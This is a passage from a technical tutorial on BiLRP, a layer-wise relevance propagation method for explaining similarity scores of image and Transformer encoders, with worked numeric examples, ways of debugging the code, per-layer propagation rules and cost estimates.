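Matrix notation shortens the proof to a line. Collect the fractions for layer l in a matrix $Q_l$, with one row for each lower neuron and one column for each upper neuron, and put the embedding entries on the diagonal of a matrix D. With primes for the second branch, the pairwise rule turns the table R of the upper layer into $Q_l R\, Q_l'^{\top}$. Over all L layers, this gives

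$$R = (Q_1 Q_2 \cdots Q_L D)\,(Q'_1 Q'_2 \cdots Q'_L D')^{\top}$$

The pairwise rule multiplies this chain from the middle outward, which creates a large table at every layer. The LRP route multiplies out each bracket first and forms only one table, at the input. Matrix multiplication is associative, so both routes give exactly the same result.

The proof requires only a dot product at the top and a redistribution fraction that factors into one number per branch. The value of γ can differ from layer to layer. If the denominators include biases, the factored and pairwise computations still agree, but both tables then sum to something other than the score.

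The table is a sum of h outer products, so its rank is at most h. With a single embedding entry, it is the outer product of two heatmaps and contains no further information about how features pair up. A longer embedding allows more independent patterns of matching features, but each additional entry requires two more passes.

### The procedure

In the following pseudocode, `x1` and `x2` are the two inputs, and the columns of `F1` and `F2` are the LRP factors.

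```
e1 = encoder(x1)          # forward passes; keep all activations
e2 = encoder(x2)

for m = 1 to h:
    F1[:, m] = LRP(x1, start = e1[m] at entry m, 0 elsewhere)
    F2[:, m] = LRP(x2, start = e2[m] at entry m, 0 elsewhere)

R = F1 @ transpose(F2)    # adds up the h outer products
compare sum(R) with dot(e1, e2)
```

One forward pass per input is enough, because all h backward passes through a branch use the same stored activations. The backward passes are independent, so a GPU can run them in batches as large as its memory allows. If the encoder ends in a ReLU, any embedding entry that is zero for either input adds nothing to the table, so the user can skip it. For images, most users pool the factors over patches of pixels before the last multiplication, which keeps the table small.

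Automatic differentiation software can do the backward passes. For a ReLU network with γ = 0, ordinary gradient code is sufficient, because each LRP factor is then gradient times input. The matrix product gives Hessian × Product without any second derivatives. Other rules require modifying the gradient calculation in some layers. Vasileiou and Eberle note in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* that such modifications affect only the backward pass and leave the model's predictions unchanged.

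Some of BiLRP's developers later used this scheme in *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023). They ran one LRP pass for each element of the dot product, using the LRP-0 rule, and combined the results with a matrix product.

The factors for an input do not depend on what it is compared with, so Vasileiou and Eberle recommend reusing them when a sentence comes up again. For example, 100 sentences form 4,950 pairs. Explaining each pair from scratch takes 9,900h passes, whereas storing the factors reduces this to 100h passes and 4,950 matrix products.

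If an input is compared with itself, both factor matrices are the same, so h passes are enough. The table is then symmetric. Its diagonal entries, which pair each feature with itself, are the sums $\sum_m R_{im}^2$, so only off-diagonal entries can be negative.

### A worked example

An example encoder has a single ReLU layer, two input features and no biases. Neuron 1 has weights (1, −1) and neuron 2 has weights (1, 1). The inputs are x = (2, 1) and x' = (3, 1).

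For x, the weighted sums are 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 + 1 = 3. For x', they are 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. All four are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and the embeddings are (1, 3) and (2, 4). The similarity is 1 · 2 + 3 · 4 = 14.

With γ = 0, take the LRP pass for entry 1 of x. It starts with relevance 1 at neuron 1. Feature 1 contributed 2 to the neuron's sum of 1 and feature 2 contributed −1, so they receive 2/1 and −1/1 of the relevance, which is 2 and −1. The pass for entry 2 starts with relevance 3, of which feature 1 receives two thirds and feature 2 one third. Together with the two passes for x', this gives:

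| Embedding entry | Value for x | Value for x' | LRP factor for x | LRP factor for x' | Rows of the outer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | (2, −1) | (3, −1) | (6, −2) and (−3, 1) |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (6, 2) and (3, 1) |
| Sum | | | | | (12, 0) and (0, 2) |

The explanation is therefore

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which sums to 14. Feature 1 of x matches feature 1 of x', feature 2 matches feature 2, and the mixed pairs have no relevance.

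Half of the relevance for the second match comes from multiplying two negative numbers. Feature 2 lowers entry 1 by 1 in both embeddings, and −1 times −1 is +1. In an ordinary LRP heatmap, a negative value means that a feature counted against the output. Here, a feature that pushes both embeddings in the same direction, up or down, makes them more alike. A reader looking at each factor separately could easily mistake feature 2 for evidence against the similarity.

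The zeros in the table also result from cancellation. Feature 1 of x and feature 2 of x' have relevances of opposite sign for entry 1, which gives −2, and of the same sign for entry 2, which gives +2. A pair with zero relevance may therefore still be involved in the similarity through several entries whose effects cancel, but this is visible only in the separate outer products, not in the final table.

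A feature's row total in the table equals the drop in score from removing that feature, as long as the inputs stay in the same linear region. Setting feature 2 of x to zero changes the embedding of x to (2, 2) and lowers the score from 14 to 12, a drop equal to the row total of 2. Setting feature 1 of x to zero gives the embedding (0, 1) and a score of 4, a drop of 10, although the row total is 12. Without feature 1, the weighted sum of neuron 1 would be −1, which the ReLU sets to 0, so this change leaves the linear region that the table describes.

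### Finding mistakes in the code

Comparing the total with the score catches some common errors, such as starting every pass with relevance 1 instead of the embedding entry. In the example, this error changes the factors to (2, −1) and (2/3, 1/3) for x, and (3/2, −1/2) and (3/4, 1/4) for x'. Each factor now sums to 1, so the table sums to 2, the number of embedding entries. Multiplying the outer product for entry m by $\phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$ before adding up fixes the error.

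Each embedding entry needs its own pass. Starting a single pass with all the entries at once would save time, but the result would include terms that the dot product doesn't contain. The pass would give (4, 0) for x and (6, 0) for x', and their outer product has 24 in its first cell and zeros elsewhere. This total, (1 + 3)(2 + 4) = 24, includes terms that multiply entry 1 of one embedding by entry 2 of the other.

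The column sums of the factor matrices give a stricter test. In a network without biases, column m of `F1` must sum to $\phi_m(x)$, and the same holds for `F2` with the second input. This gives 2h checks instead of one, and a failed check points to the branch and embedding entry where the error occurred. Errors of opposite sign can cancel in the grand total, but they are less likely to go undetected in the column sums.

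Column sums still cannot detect a rule that divides relevance wrongly while preserving the total. For that, set γ to zero in every layer and compare each factor with gradient times input, which in a ReLU network should agree up to rounding. (Pooling layers pass this test if they follow the gradient rule above.)

One extra LRP pass can test the final multiplication. It runs through the first branch, starting with relevance $\phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$ at all entries m at once. Because LRP is linear in its starting relevance, the result must equal the row totals of R. In the example, the pass starts with 2 at neuron 1 and 12 at neuron 2. Neuron 1 sends 4 and −2 to the features, and neuron 2 sends 8 and 4, for totals of 12 and 2. When only a heatmap on one input is needed, this pass also takes the least compute, since it replaces 2h passes.

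In networks with biases, the totals will be off even if the code is correct. Vasileiou and Eberle attribute the remaining gap in their Transformer explanations to biases, whose share is not assigned to any token. A programmer can temporarily set the biases to zero to see whether the gap closes. This changes the model, so it should be used only to test the code, not to produce the explanation.

### Cosine similarity

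The simplest way to explain a cosine similarity is to treat the two embedding lengths as constants and divide the table by them:

$$R^{\cos}_{ii'} = \frac{1}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x')\rVert} \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{im} R_{i'm}$$

Dividing each factor matrix by the length of its own embedding has the same effect and is more convenient when the factors are stored. In the example, the lengths are √10 and √20, so the cosine is 14/√200, or about 0.990. The relevances of the two matches become 0.849 and 0.141.

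It may seem more accurate to include the lengths in the derivatives, since they do depend on the inputs. But in a network without biases, doubling an input doubles its embedding and leaves the cosine unchanged. By Euler's theorem, the gradient-times-input values over the features of either input must then sum to zero. The same holds for every row and column of Hessian × Product, whatever the similarity. For the example, the two treatments give:

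| Treatment of the lengths | $R_{11}$ | $R_{12}$ | $R_{21}$ | $R_{22}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.849 | 0 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.990 |
| Differentiated | 0.119 | −0.119 | −0.119 | 0.119 | 0 |

The lower row describes how changes in the features affect the angle between the embeddings, which can be useful but does not divide up the score. Vasileiou and Eberle face a similar problem inside Transformers, where layer normalisation divides activations by their standard deviation. They also treat the denominator as a constant in the backward pass to restore conservation.

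Content in one input that has no counterpart in the other can lower the cosine by making the embedding longer. The table does not show this effect because the explanation treats the lengths as constants. Suppose the embeddings are (3, 4) and (1, 0), and that in the first input one feature produces the 3 and another produces the 4. The cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. Without the second feature it would be 1, but the explanation gives that feature no relevance because it adds nothing to the dot product. The table therefore explains a high cosine better than a low one.

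### Branches with different encoders

Both branches usually share one encoder, but the factorisation proof never relies on that. Let φ process the first input and ψ the second, with embeddings of the same length. Then

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \big[\text{LRP}(\phi_m, x)\big]_i\, \big[\text{LRP}(\psi_m, x')\big]_{i'}$$

The two inputs can have different numbers of features, which makes the table rectangular. Each encoder can also have its own propagation rules. Swapping the inputs no longer transposes the table unless the encoders are swapped too.

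CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, is a natural candidate for using BiLRP with two different encoders. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to maximise the similarity between an image and its caption. A BiLRP table for an image and a caption would connect image patches with words. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) applies BiLRP to CLIP, but it compares images with images, using the image encoder in both branches. We therefore can't judge from its results how well the method works across different encoders. Conservation would hold under the usual conditions, but a rule that gives clean explanations for one architecture may give noisy ones for the other, and noise in either factor carries over to the product.

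Some retrieval models use more than one dot product. ColBERT, which Opitz and colleagues describe, has separate encoders for the query and the candidate text and produces an embedding for each token. It matches each query token to the candidate token with the largest dot product, then adds up these maxima. For a given pair of texts, the matches are fixed, so the score is a sum of ordinary dot products. As with max-pooling, one can therefore compute a BiLRP table for each match and add the tables.

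ColBERT's matches between token embeddings may not explain a similarity score in terms of the input tokens. Opitz and colleagues caution that a token's embedding also contains information from the surrounding text, so two embeddings can align without their input tokens aligning. Propagating each match back to the input would address this, but it would take 2h passes per match.

### Replacing LRP with another method

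The final multiplication does not depend on how the factors were computed, so another attribution method can supply them, but the explanation then loses its deep Taylor interpretation.

For the table to divide up the score, a replacement must keep the signs of the relevances. Taking absolute values in the example would turn the factors for entry 1 into (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the table would have the rows (12, 4) and (6, 2). The mixed pairs would then appear to support the similarity, although their effects cancel.

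The relevances for each entry must also sum to that entry. Integrated gradients, the single-input method that integrated Jacobians extend, explains the difference between the outputs for the actual input and for a reference input. If the reference input b has the embedding φ(b), the products sum to

$$\langle \phi(x) - \phi(b),\; \phi(x') - \phi(b) \rangle$$

This equals the similarity if φ(b) is zero, but generally not otherwise. Integrated Jacobians come in two versions. Opitz and colleagues report that one guarantees a table that sums exactly to the score but requires fine-tuning the encoder first, while the other works on any existing encoder but is approximate. In their example with a similarity of 0.618, 50 steps along the path left an error of 0.001. Fine-tuning is a serious drawback for someone who has to explain a model already in use, because the explanation would then describe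 a slightly different model.

### Available code

Since the last step is a single matrix product, most of the work in implementing BiLRP is in the LRP passes. Zennit, an open-source LRP library for PyTorch, can run these passes. Anders, Neumann and colleagues presented the library in a 2021 software paper. Kauffmann and colleagues used Zennit with its default LRP parameters to compute BiLRP explanations for encoders based on ResNet50, a common image network. They have published their full code, which is a good starting point for image encoders of this type.

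For text, Vasileiou and Eberle published a repository called *xai similarity transformers*. It covers BERT, its multilingual version mBERT, the sentence encoder SBERT and GPT-Neo, an open model similar to GPT-3. They changed the backward pass in the models' own source files and marked the relevant lines with a comment, so a reader can find them and copy them to another Transformer. But the README lists the BiLRP implementation itself as still to be done. Anyone starting from that version has to add a few lines of code for the loop over embedding entries and the matrix product. They should also run the column-sum test before using the tables.

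## Choosing the propagation rule for each layer

Infinitely many rules pass the column-sum test, which requires only that a rule's fractions add up to one. The user therefore has to choose a rule for each layer, and the choice affects which pairs of features the explanation highlights. In a ReLU network, this mostly means choosing γ. Batch normalisation, attention and a few other layers need their own rules.

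### What γ does to a pairwise table

In the earlier two-feature example, x = (2, 1), x' = (3, 1) and the similarity is 14. Neuron 1 has weights (1, −1) and neuron 2 has weights (1, 1). With γ = 0, the table has the rows (12, 0) and (0, 2). Changing γ affects only neuron 1. Neuron 2 has no negative weights, so a positive γ multiplies all its contributions by the same number and leaves their fractions unchanged.

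At γ = 1, feature 1 of x contributes 4 to neuron 1 instead of 2, while feature 2 still contributes −1. These sum to 3, and the neuron has relevance 1, so the features receive 4/3 and −1/3. For x' the contributions are 6 and −1, the relevance is 2, and the features receive 2.4 and −0.4. Adding the outer product of these factors to the unchanged one from neuron 2 gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 3.2 & -0.53 \\ -0.8 & 0.13 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 9.2 & 1.47 \\ 2.2 & 1.13 \end{pmatrix}$$

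As γ grows without limit, feature 2's share in neuron 1 approaches zero in both branches. The last column below shows what $R_{11}$ would be if the table were the product of two heatmaps with the same row and column totals.

| γ | $R_{11}$ | $R_{12}$ | $R_{21}$ | $R_{22}$ | $R_{11}$ from the totals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10.29 |
| 0.25 | 10.55 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 9.49 |
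| 1 | 9.20 | 1.47 | 2.20 | 1.13 | 8.69 |
| No limit | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7.86 |

Every row sums to 14, but the pattern loses contrast as γ grows. At γ = 0, the negative terms from neuron 1 cancel the positive terms from neuron 2 in the mixed pairs. A larger γ shrinks the negative terms, so these pairs start to look like evidence for the similarity. The match between the two second features also weakens, because half of it came from both inputs lowering neuron 1. As γ goes to infinity, the table comes within 0.14 of what two separate heatmaps would give.

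Removing feature 1 of x lowers the similarity score by 10. This matches the feature's row total in the limit, but its row total at γ = 0 is 12, so we can't yet conclude that γ = 0 is correct.

### Noise and rank collapse

A positive γ becomes more useful with depth. For example, in a stack of two-neuron layers, the first neuron in each layer might pass a fraction p of its relevance to the first neuron below, and the second neuron might pass a fraction q. The rest goes to the second neuron below, and p and q are the same at every layer. If one LRP pass starts from each top neuron with relevance 1, the amounts that the two passes assign to the first neuron after n layers differ by (p − q)ⁿ.

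| Fractions | Pass from the first neuron, after 5 layers | Pass from the second neuron, after 5 layers |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5, q = −0.5 | (16.5, −15.5) | (−15.5, 16.5) |
| p = 0.7, q = 0.4 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

LRP-0 allows fractions above one and below zero, so differences can grow from layer to layer. This produces large numbers of opposite sign that nearly cancel and look like noise in a heatmap. With non-negative fractions, p − q always lies between −1 and 1, and the passes tend to become alike. Raising γ moves the fractions from their LRP-0 values towards non-negative ones.

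This second effect is that the z⁺ rule's matrix product converges to a rank-one matrix. Sixt and colleagues prove this for any sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. The columns of the product lie in a cone, and each further matrix replaces them with mixtures of themselves, which narrows the cone. In simulations, the product converged exponentially fast. In their VGG-16 example, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on the same image are almost identical.

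BiLRP propagates relevance from embedding entries instead of classes, so the same convergence would reduce the table to the product of two heatmaps. This is an inference, because Sixt and colleagues studied explanations of single inputs. Their theorem also does not cover LRP-γ at a finite γ, where negative weights still produce negative fractions.

Allowing negative fractions does not guarantee that a rule avoids this collapse. Sixt and colleagues also tested the αβ rule, which weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, usually with α − β = 1. It still converged at the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1, and on ResNet-50 it converged considerably even at α = 5. Large enough values prevented the collapse but produced noisy heatmaps. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a theory of the same failures that does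 not require non-negative matrices and extends to LRP.

Convolutions slow the convergence. With 1 × 1 kernels, relevance never moves between image locations, so each location converges separately. Overlapping kernels spread relevance across locations. Sixt and colleagues still found considerable convergence across the whole image in ResNet-50, whose last feature maps measure only 7 × 7.

They measured convergence by starting the backward pass from random relevance vectors and computing the cosine similarity of the results. BiLRP users can do something similar at no extra cost, because the columns of the factor matrix `F1` already come from different starting points. In the two-feature example, the cosine between the two columns for x rises from 0.60 at γ = 0 to 0.76 at γ = 1 and 0.89 in the limit. If most pairs of columns in a real encoder have a cosine near one, the table probably contains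 little more than two heatmaps. (Two entries can also have similar columns because they really do respond to the same features, so the comparison with a lower γ matters more than the value itself.)

### The settings for VGG-16 and the table network

Eberle and colleagues lowered γ in steps from the pixels to the embedding. Their layer numbers count convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling layers separately, and the steps coincide with pooling layers:

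| VGG-16 layers | Convolutions | Rule | Width of the feature maps for a 128-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | z^B | 128 |
| 2–10 | 3 | γ = 0.5 | 128, then 64 |
| 11–17 | 3 | γ = 0.25 | 32 |
| 18–24 | 3 | γ = 0.1 | 16 |
| 25–31 | 3 | γ = 0 | 8 |

The last column suggests a reason for this order. Near the pixels, a 3 × 3 kernel mixes relevance only among close neighbours, so a large γ blurs the explanation slightly. In the last group, the same kernel spans three eighths of the image's width, and mixing there could destroy the match between a head in one image and a head in the other. Noise has also built up through more layers by the time the backward pass reaches the pixels.

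Eberle and colleagues compared explanations of VGG-16 similarities at different values of γ and found that intermediate values worked best. Low values gave noisy explanations with many negative scores, while high values gave mostly positive scores that were less selective for the exact patterns that matched. They judged the explanations by eye, but their conclusion agrees with the small calculations above and with their digit-matching experiment, where the best γ was also small and positive.

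In the network that compares astronomical tables, every convolution uses γ = 0.5. This network probably tolerates a higher value because its convolutions only detect single digits. Fixed pooling layers above them combine the digits into pairs, with one embedding entry per pair. Max-pooling and min-pooling pass relevance only to the selected neuron, so the relevance for "12" and "47" is already in different digit maps when the backward pass reaches the convolutions.

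A later project, *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities*, used LRP-0 and summed the relevances over regions of 15 × 15 pixels. The summing cancels much of the noise, which may be why the project didn't need a positive γ. Summing over regions only helps if the reader doesn't need finer detail.

### Pixels, biases and small denominators

The first layer needs a different rule because its inputs are pixel values, not ReLU activations. LRP-0 and LRP-γ give no relevance to an input of zero, but a black pixel can matter as much as a white one. The z^B rule, which comes from the original deep Taylor paper, uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, $l_j$ and $u_j$:

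$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_j z_{jk}} R_k, \qquad z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk} - l_j w_{jk}^{+} - u_j w_{jk}^{-}$$

Here $w^{-}$ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. Suppose pixels range from 0 for ink to 1 for paper, and a neuron detects the edge between an ink pixel and a paper pixel by giving the ink pixel weight −1 and the paper pixel weight 1. LRP-0 assigns all the relevance to the paper pixel. Under the z^B rule, both pixels have $z_{jk} = 1$, so each receives half.

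The z^B rule makes all the shares non-negative, so it blurs the explanation somewhat, but only within the first layer's kernel. The software needs the range of pixel values after any rescaling. Testing the code by comparing the factors with gradient times input requires replacing z^B with LRP-0 and setting γ to zero.

The propagation rule's denominator can include a neuron's bias or leave it out, and both options have drawbacks. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −2.9 to a neuron with a bias of 2, so its activation is 2.1. If the bias is included, the features receive 3 and −2.9, and the bias keeps the remaining 2. If it is left out, the fractions are 30 and −29, and the features receive 63 and −60.9. These add up to 2.1, so conservation holds, but they are too inflated to be useful. Including the bias is generally safer, and the user should report how much of the score reaches the features.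 That amount can exceed the score if the biases are negative.

A weighted sum near zero causes the same trouble without any bias. The ε rule adds a small positive number to the size of the denominator:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}(z_k)} R_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk}$$

This keeps the fractions finite, but they no longer sum to one. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) classifies LRP-γ as a rule under which every neuron passes on exactly its own relevance, whereas under LRP-ε the proportion lost varies between neurons. In BiLRP, the losses of the two branches compound. In the two-feature example, ε = 0.5 leaves a total of 10.2 out of 14. Values of ε used only to prevent division by zero are far smaller and have little effect.

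### Batch normalisation and residual connections

Unlike VGG-16, ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation and residual connections. After each convolution, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean, divides by a stored standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, where a block is a group of layers.

After training, the numbers in batch normalisation are fixed, so it is a linear function and can be merged with the convolution before it. For example, a convolution with weights (2, −4), followed by batch normalisation with a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 2, a scale of −1 and a shift of 1, becomes a single layer with weights (−1, 2) and a bias of 2.5. The negative scale flips the signs of the weights, so applying LRP-γ before merging would boost the first weight, which actually inhibits the neuron. Merging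 also creates biases in networks whose convolutions have none, so BiLRP tables for a ResNet generally do not sum exactly to the score.

Zennit does this merging temporarily, using a tool called a canonizer (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021, *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*). For ResNets, another canonizer splits each block into parts so that the addition at the end of the block becomes a separate step with its own rule.

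The natural rule for an addition is to divide relevance between the two terms in proportion to their values. If the skip connection contributes 9 and the block 1, they receive 90% and 10%. If they contribute 5 and −4, their sum is 1, so the fractions are 5 and −4, which can add noise. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) instead splits relevance equally between the branches when explaining a weather model. This is stable and conserves the total, but it gives half the relevance even to a block that contributed almost nothing. For a similarity explanation, proportional splitting seems the better default because it follows the activations.

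Kauffmann and colleagues used Zennit's default values for ResNet-50, but these depend on the composite, which assigns a rule to each layer, and their methods do not name the composite. Anyone reproducing their explanations should therefore take the composite and its parameter values from the published code. Anders and colleagues present the EpsilonGammaBox composite as best practice. It uses LRP-ε for dense layers, LRP-γ for convolutions and z^B for the first convolution. It applies the same γ to all convolutions unless the user changes it, whereas the VGG-16 schedule lowers γ towards the embedding. Given the risk of collapse in the small upper feature maps of a ResNet, it would be worth computing a few explanations with a constant γ and a few with a decreasing one.

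### Signed activations

LRP-γ boosts positive weights, on the assumption that a positive weight makes a positive contribution. This assumption fails when the activation is negative. With activations (−1, −3) and weights (1, −1), the contributions are −1 and 3, which sum to 2. At γ = 1 the rule doubles the negative contribution to −2, which reduces the sum to 1 and changes the fractions of the sum from −0.5 and 1.5 to −2 and 3. At γ = 2 the sum is zero, so the fractions are undefined.

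One remedy is to boost contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's sum, whatever the sign of the weight. In this example, with γ = 1, the contributions become −1 and 6, giving fractions of −0.2 and 1.2. A simpler remedy is to use LRP-0 wherever activations can be negative. With either remedy, the fractions still sum to one and BiLRP's factorisation still holds.

The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in Transformers, can produce negative activations and is not positively homogeneous. For an input of 1, it outputs 0.84, but gradient times input gives 1.08. For an input of −1, it outputs −0.16, but gradient times input gives +0.08, which has the wrong sign. Since each GELU has only one input, LRP can pass the GELU's relevance to that input unchanged.

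### Attention and layer normalisation

A Transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and attention combines information from different tokens. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. The dot products between queries and keys go through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one for each token. The output for a token is the average of all the values with these weights. With the queries, keys and values in the matrices Q, K and V,

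$$A = \text{softmax}\big(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k}\big), \qquad O = AV$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Both the weights A and the values V depend on the input, so attention multiplies quantities that all vary. Without the softmax, doubling the tokens would multiply the output by eight, and gradient times input would sum to three times the output. If each branch consisted of one such layer, Hessian × Product would sum to nine times the similarity.

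Ali, Schnake and colleagues proposed conservative propagation (CP-LRP) in 2022 to restore conservation. It treats A as a constant, which makes the output linear in the values, and sends all relevance through V, so the queries and keys receive none. Achtibat and colleagues (2024) objected that this ignores how the model computes its attention weights, and proposed AttnLRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes AttnLRP's rules. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance at O to A and half to V. It passes A's half back through the softmax using a first-order Taylor expansion, then divides it equally between Q and K.

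Layer normalisation is the other obstacle. It subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation that both depend on the token's current activations, so it cannot be merged into a neighbouring layer as batch normalisation can. For example, the activations (3, 1) have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so they become (1, −1). Any other pair with the larger number first also becomes (1, −1), so the gradient is zero and gradient times input assigns nothing to either activation. If the standard deviation is held constant, gradient times input assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the two activations for the first output, and these sum to that output's value of 1.

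*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* uses a cruder rule that passes relevance straight through the layer, which here gives 1 and 0. Each token's total relevance at this layer is the same under both rules, but they divide it differently among the token's activations, so the layers below can move it to different tokens.

For BiLRP, *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* uses the conservative rules. Vasileiou and Eberle hold the attention weights and the denominator of layer normalisation constant, pass relevance through GELUs in proportion to the activations, and use LRP-0 everywhere else. Even without a positive γ, their result differs from Hessian × Product, because the two methods are equal at γ = 0 for ReLU networks but not for networks with attention. Their explanations show which tokens' content reached the matching embedding entries, but not why the model attended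 to those tokens.

Papers from 2026 still differ on which rules to use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists CP-LRP and a newer method, DAVE, as holding attention and layer normalisation statistics fixed, unlike AttnLRP. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for vision Transformers, also holds attention fixed but uses LRP-γ in the linear and convolutional layers. It can explain any differentiable number that the network computes, including an embedding entry, so it could in principle supply BiLRP's factors.

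Before the backward pass, *HiLRP* checks the normalisation layers and aborts if one still runs its ordinary computation. This safeguard is worth copying because one missed layer can break conservation without raising an error.

### Dependence on the order of computation

You et al. found that when relevance is split equally between the factors of a product, the explanation depends on how the programmer grouped the factors. For example, the product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. Computing it as (2 · 3) · 4 gives a relevance of 12 to the 4 and 12 to the bracket, which is split into 6 each for the 2 and the 3. Computing it as 2 · (3 · 4) gives 12 to the 2 and 6 each to the 3 and the 4, so the 2 and the 4 swap relevances even though the function is the same.

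To test this in a network, they built two attention models without the softmax that classify handwritten digits. The models had the same weights and differed only in whether they computed $(QK^{\top})V$ or $Q(K^{\top}V)$. AttnLRP's explanations for the two models had a correlation of only 0.79. The softmax prevents this reordering in ordinary attention, so the experiment does not show how large the effect is there.

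BiLRP avoids the problem at the dot product between the embeddings by assigning each product to a pair instead of splitting it. The problem would return inside each encoder if the user chose AttnLRP's rules. Holding A constant prevents this because it leaves no product of two varying quantities to split.

LRP-γ has a similar weakness even without products. Suppose one neuron computes $x_1 + x_2$, another computes $x_2$, and the output is the first minus the second, which equals $x_1$ for positive inputs. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, LRP-0 gives relevances of 1 and 0, as it would for a network that copies $x_1$. LRP-γ with γ = 1 gives 2/3 and 1/3. Merging linear layers before applying the rule reduces this dependence on how the network computes its output, but can't remove it where a ReLU separates the layers. Two encoders that assign the same scores can therefore have different BiLRP tables, and comparisons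 between architectures should account for this.

### Positional encodings

Attention by itself ignores word order, so Transformers add information about each token's position. BERT adds a learned position vector to each word's vector. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proves that an explanation violates conservation if it discards the relevance of these position vectors. The paper's rule divides the relevance of each sum between its two terms in proportion to their values, up to a small ε. The same rule works for fixed sine and cosine encodings, which are also added at the input.

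The loss can be larger in a pairwise explanation. Suppose that for one embedding entry, a token in the first text receives 3 from its word and 1 from its position, and a token in the second text receives 2 from each. Their pairwise relevance is 4 · 4 = 16:

| | Word, second text: 2 | Position, second text: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Word, first text: 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Position, first text: 1 | 2 | 2 |

Keeping only the word vectors leaves 6 of the total of 16. The simplest way to conserve the total is to stop the backward pass at the sum of the word and position vectors, which counts position as part of the token. Separating the two vectors takes no further LRP passes and would show whether two words matched partly because they had similar positions. BiLRP would give all four pairings of word and position vectors, but this extension is inferred from the rule, because Bakish and colleagues explain single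 inputs rather than pairs.

Many newer language models use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys according to position. Bakish and colleagues extend AttnLRP to assign relevance to these rotations, because relevance has to flow back through the attention weights to reach them. If the attention weights are fixed, rotary encodings receive no relevance and the total relevance does not change. In its last step, their method adds up only the positive relevances of each token. BiLRP should omit that step because it needs the signs of both factors.

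### Rules by layer type

| Layer | Rule to start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | z^B | Lets black pixels receive relevance |
| Convolution with ReLU | LRP-γ, with γ falling from about 0.5 near the pixels to 0 near the embedding | Reduces noise while keeping embedding entries distinct |
| Dense layer, or any layer with signed activations | LRP-0, with a very small ε if needed | LRP-γ can boost the wrong contributions |
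| Max-, min- or sum-pooling | Gradient rule for pooling | Follows the values that the layer passed on |
| Batch normalisation | Merge with the adjacent linear layer | Gives the weights their effective signs |
| Residual addition | Split in proportion to the two terms | Follows what each path contributed |
| Layer normalisation | Hold the standard deviation constant | Restores conservation |
| GELU | Pass relevance through unchanged | Gradient times input can have the wrong sign |
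| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant | Restores conservation and avoids splitting products |
| Position vectors added at the input | Count with the token, or split in proportion | Discarding them loses part of the score |

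## Reducing the cost for deep encoders

An LRP pass takes about as long under any of these rules, so the time for a BiLRP explanation depends mainly on the number of passes. Eberle and colleagues' main VGG-16 experiment used the activations at layer 31, the last layer before the classifier, as the embedding. For a 128 × 128 image, this layer has 512 feature maps of size 4 × 4, or 8,192 entries. BiLRP runs one pass per entry in each branch, so a single pair of images takes 16,384 passes. At 200 passes per second, which is within the range Samek and colleagues give for a GPU, one pair would take about 82 seconds.

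Earlier layers have fewer but larger feature maps, which makes the embedding longer. Eberle and colleagues also built similarity models on the output of each of the other pooling layers:

| VGG-16 layer | Feature maps for a 128-pixel image | Embedding entries | LRP passes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 of 64 × 64 | 262,144 | 524,288 |
| 10 | 128 of 32 × 32 | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| 17 | 256 of 16 × 16 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
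| 24 | 512 of 8 × 8 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| 31 | 512 of 4 × 4 | 8,192 | 16,384 |

Image size matters even more. Doubling the width and height quadruples both the number of passes and the work in each pass, so the total work grows sixteenfold.

Networks that average each final feature map to a single number need less computation. A standard ResNet-50 ends in 2,048 such averages, so BiLRP needs 4,096 passes per pair of images. Kauffmann and colleagues, who used encoders of this family, describe computing one LRP explanation for every neuron of the representation and don't mention a way to shorten the process.

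The finished table is large too. Each image has 16,384 pixels, so with the colour channels added up, the table has about 268 million entries, one for each pair of pixels. At four bytes each, they take up 1.1 gigabytes.

### Random projection

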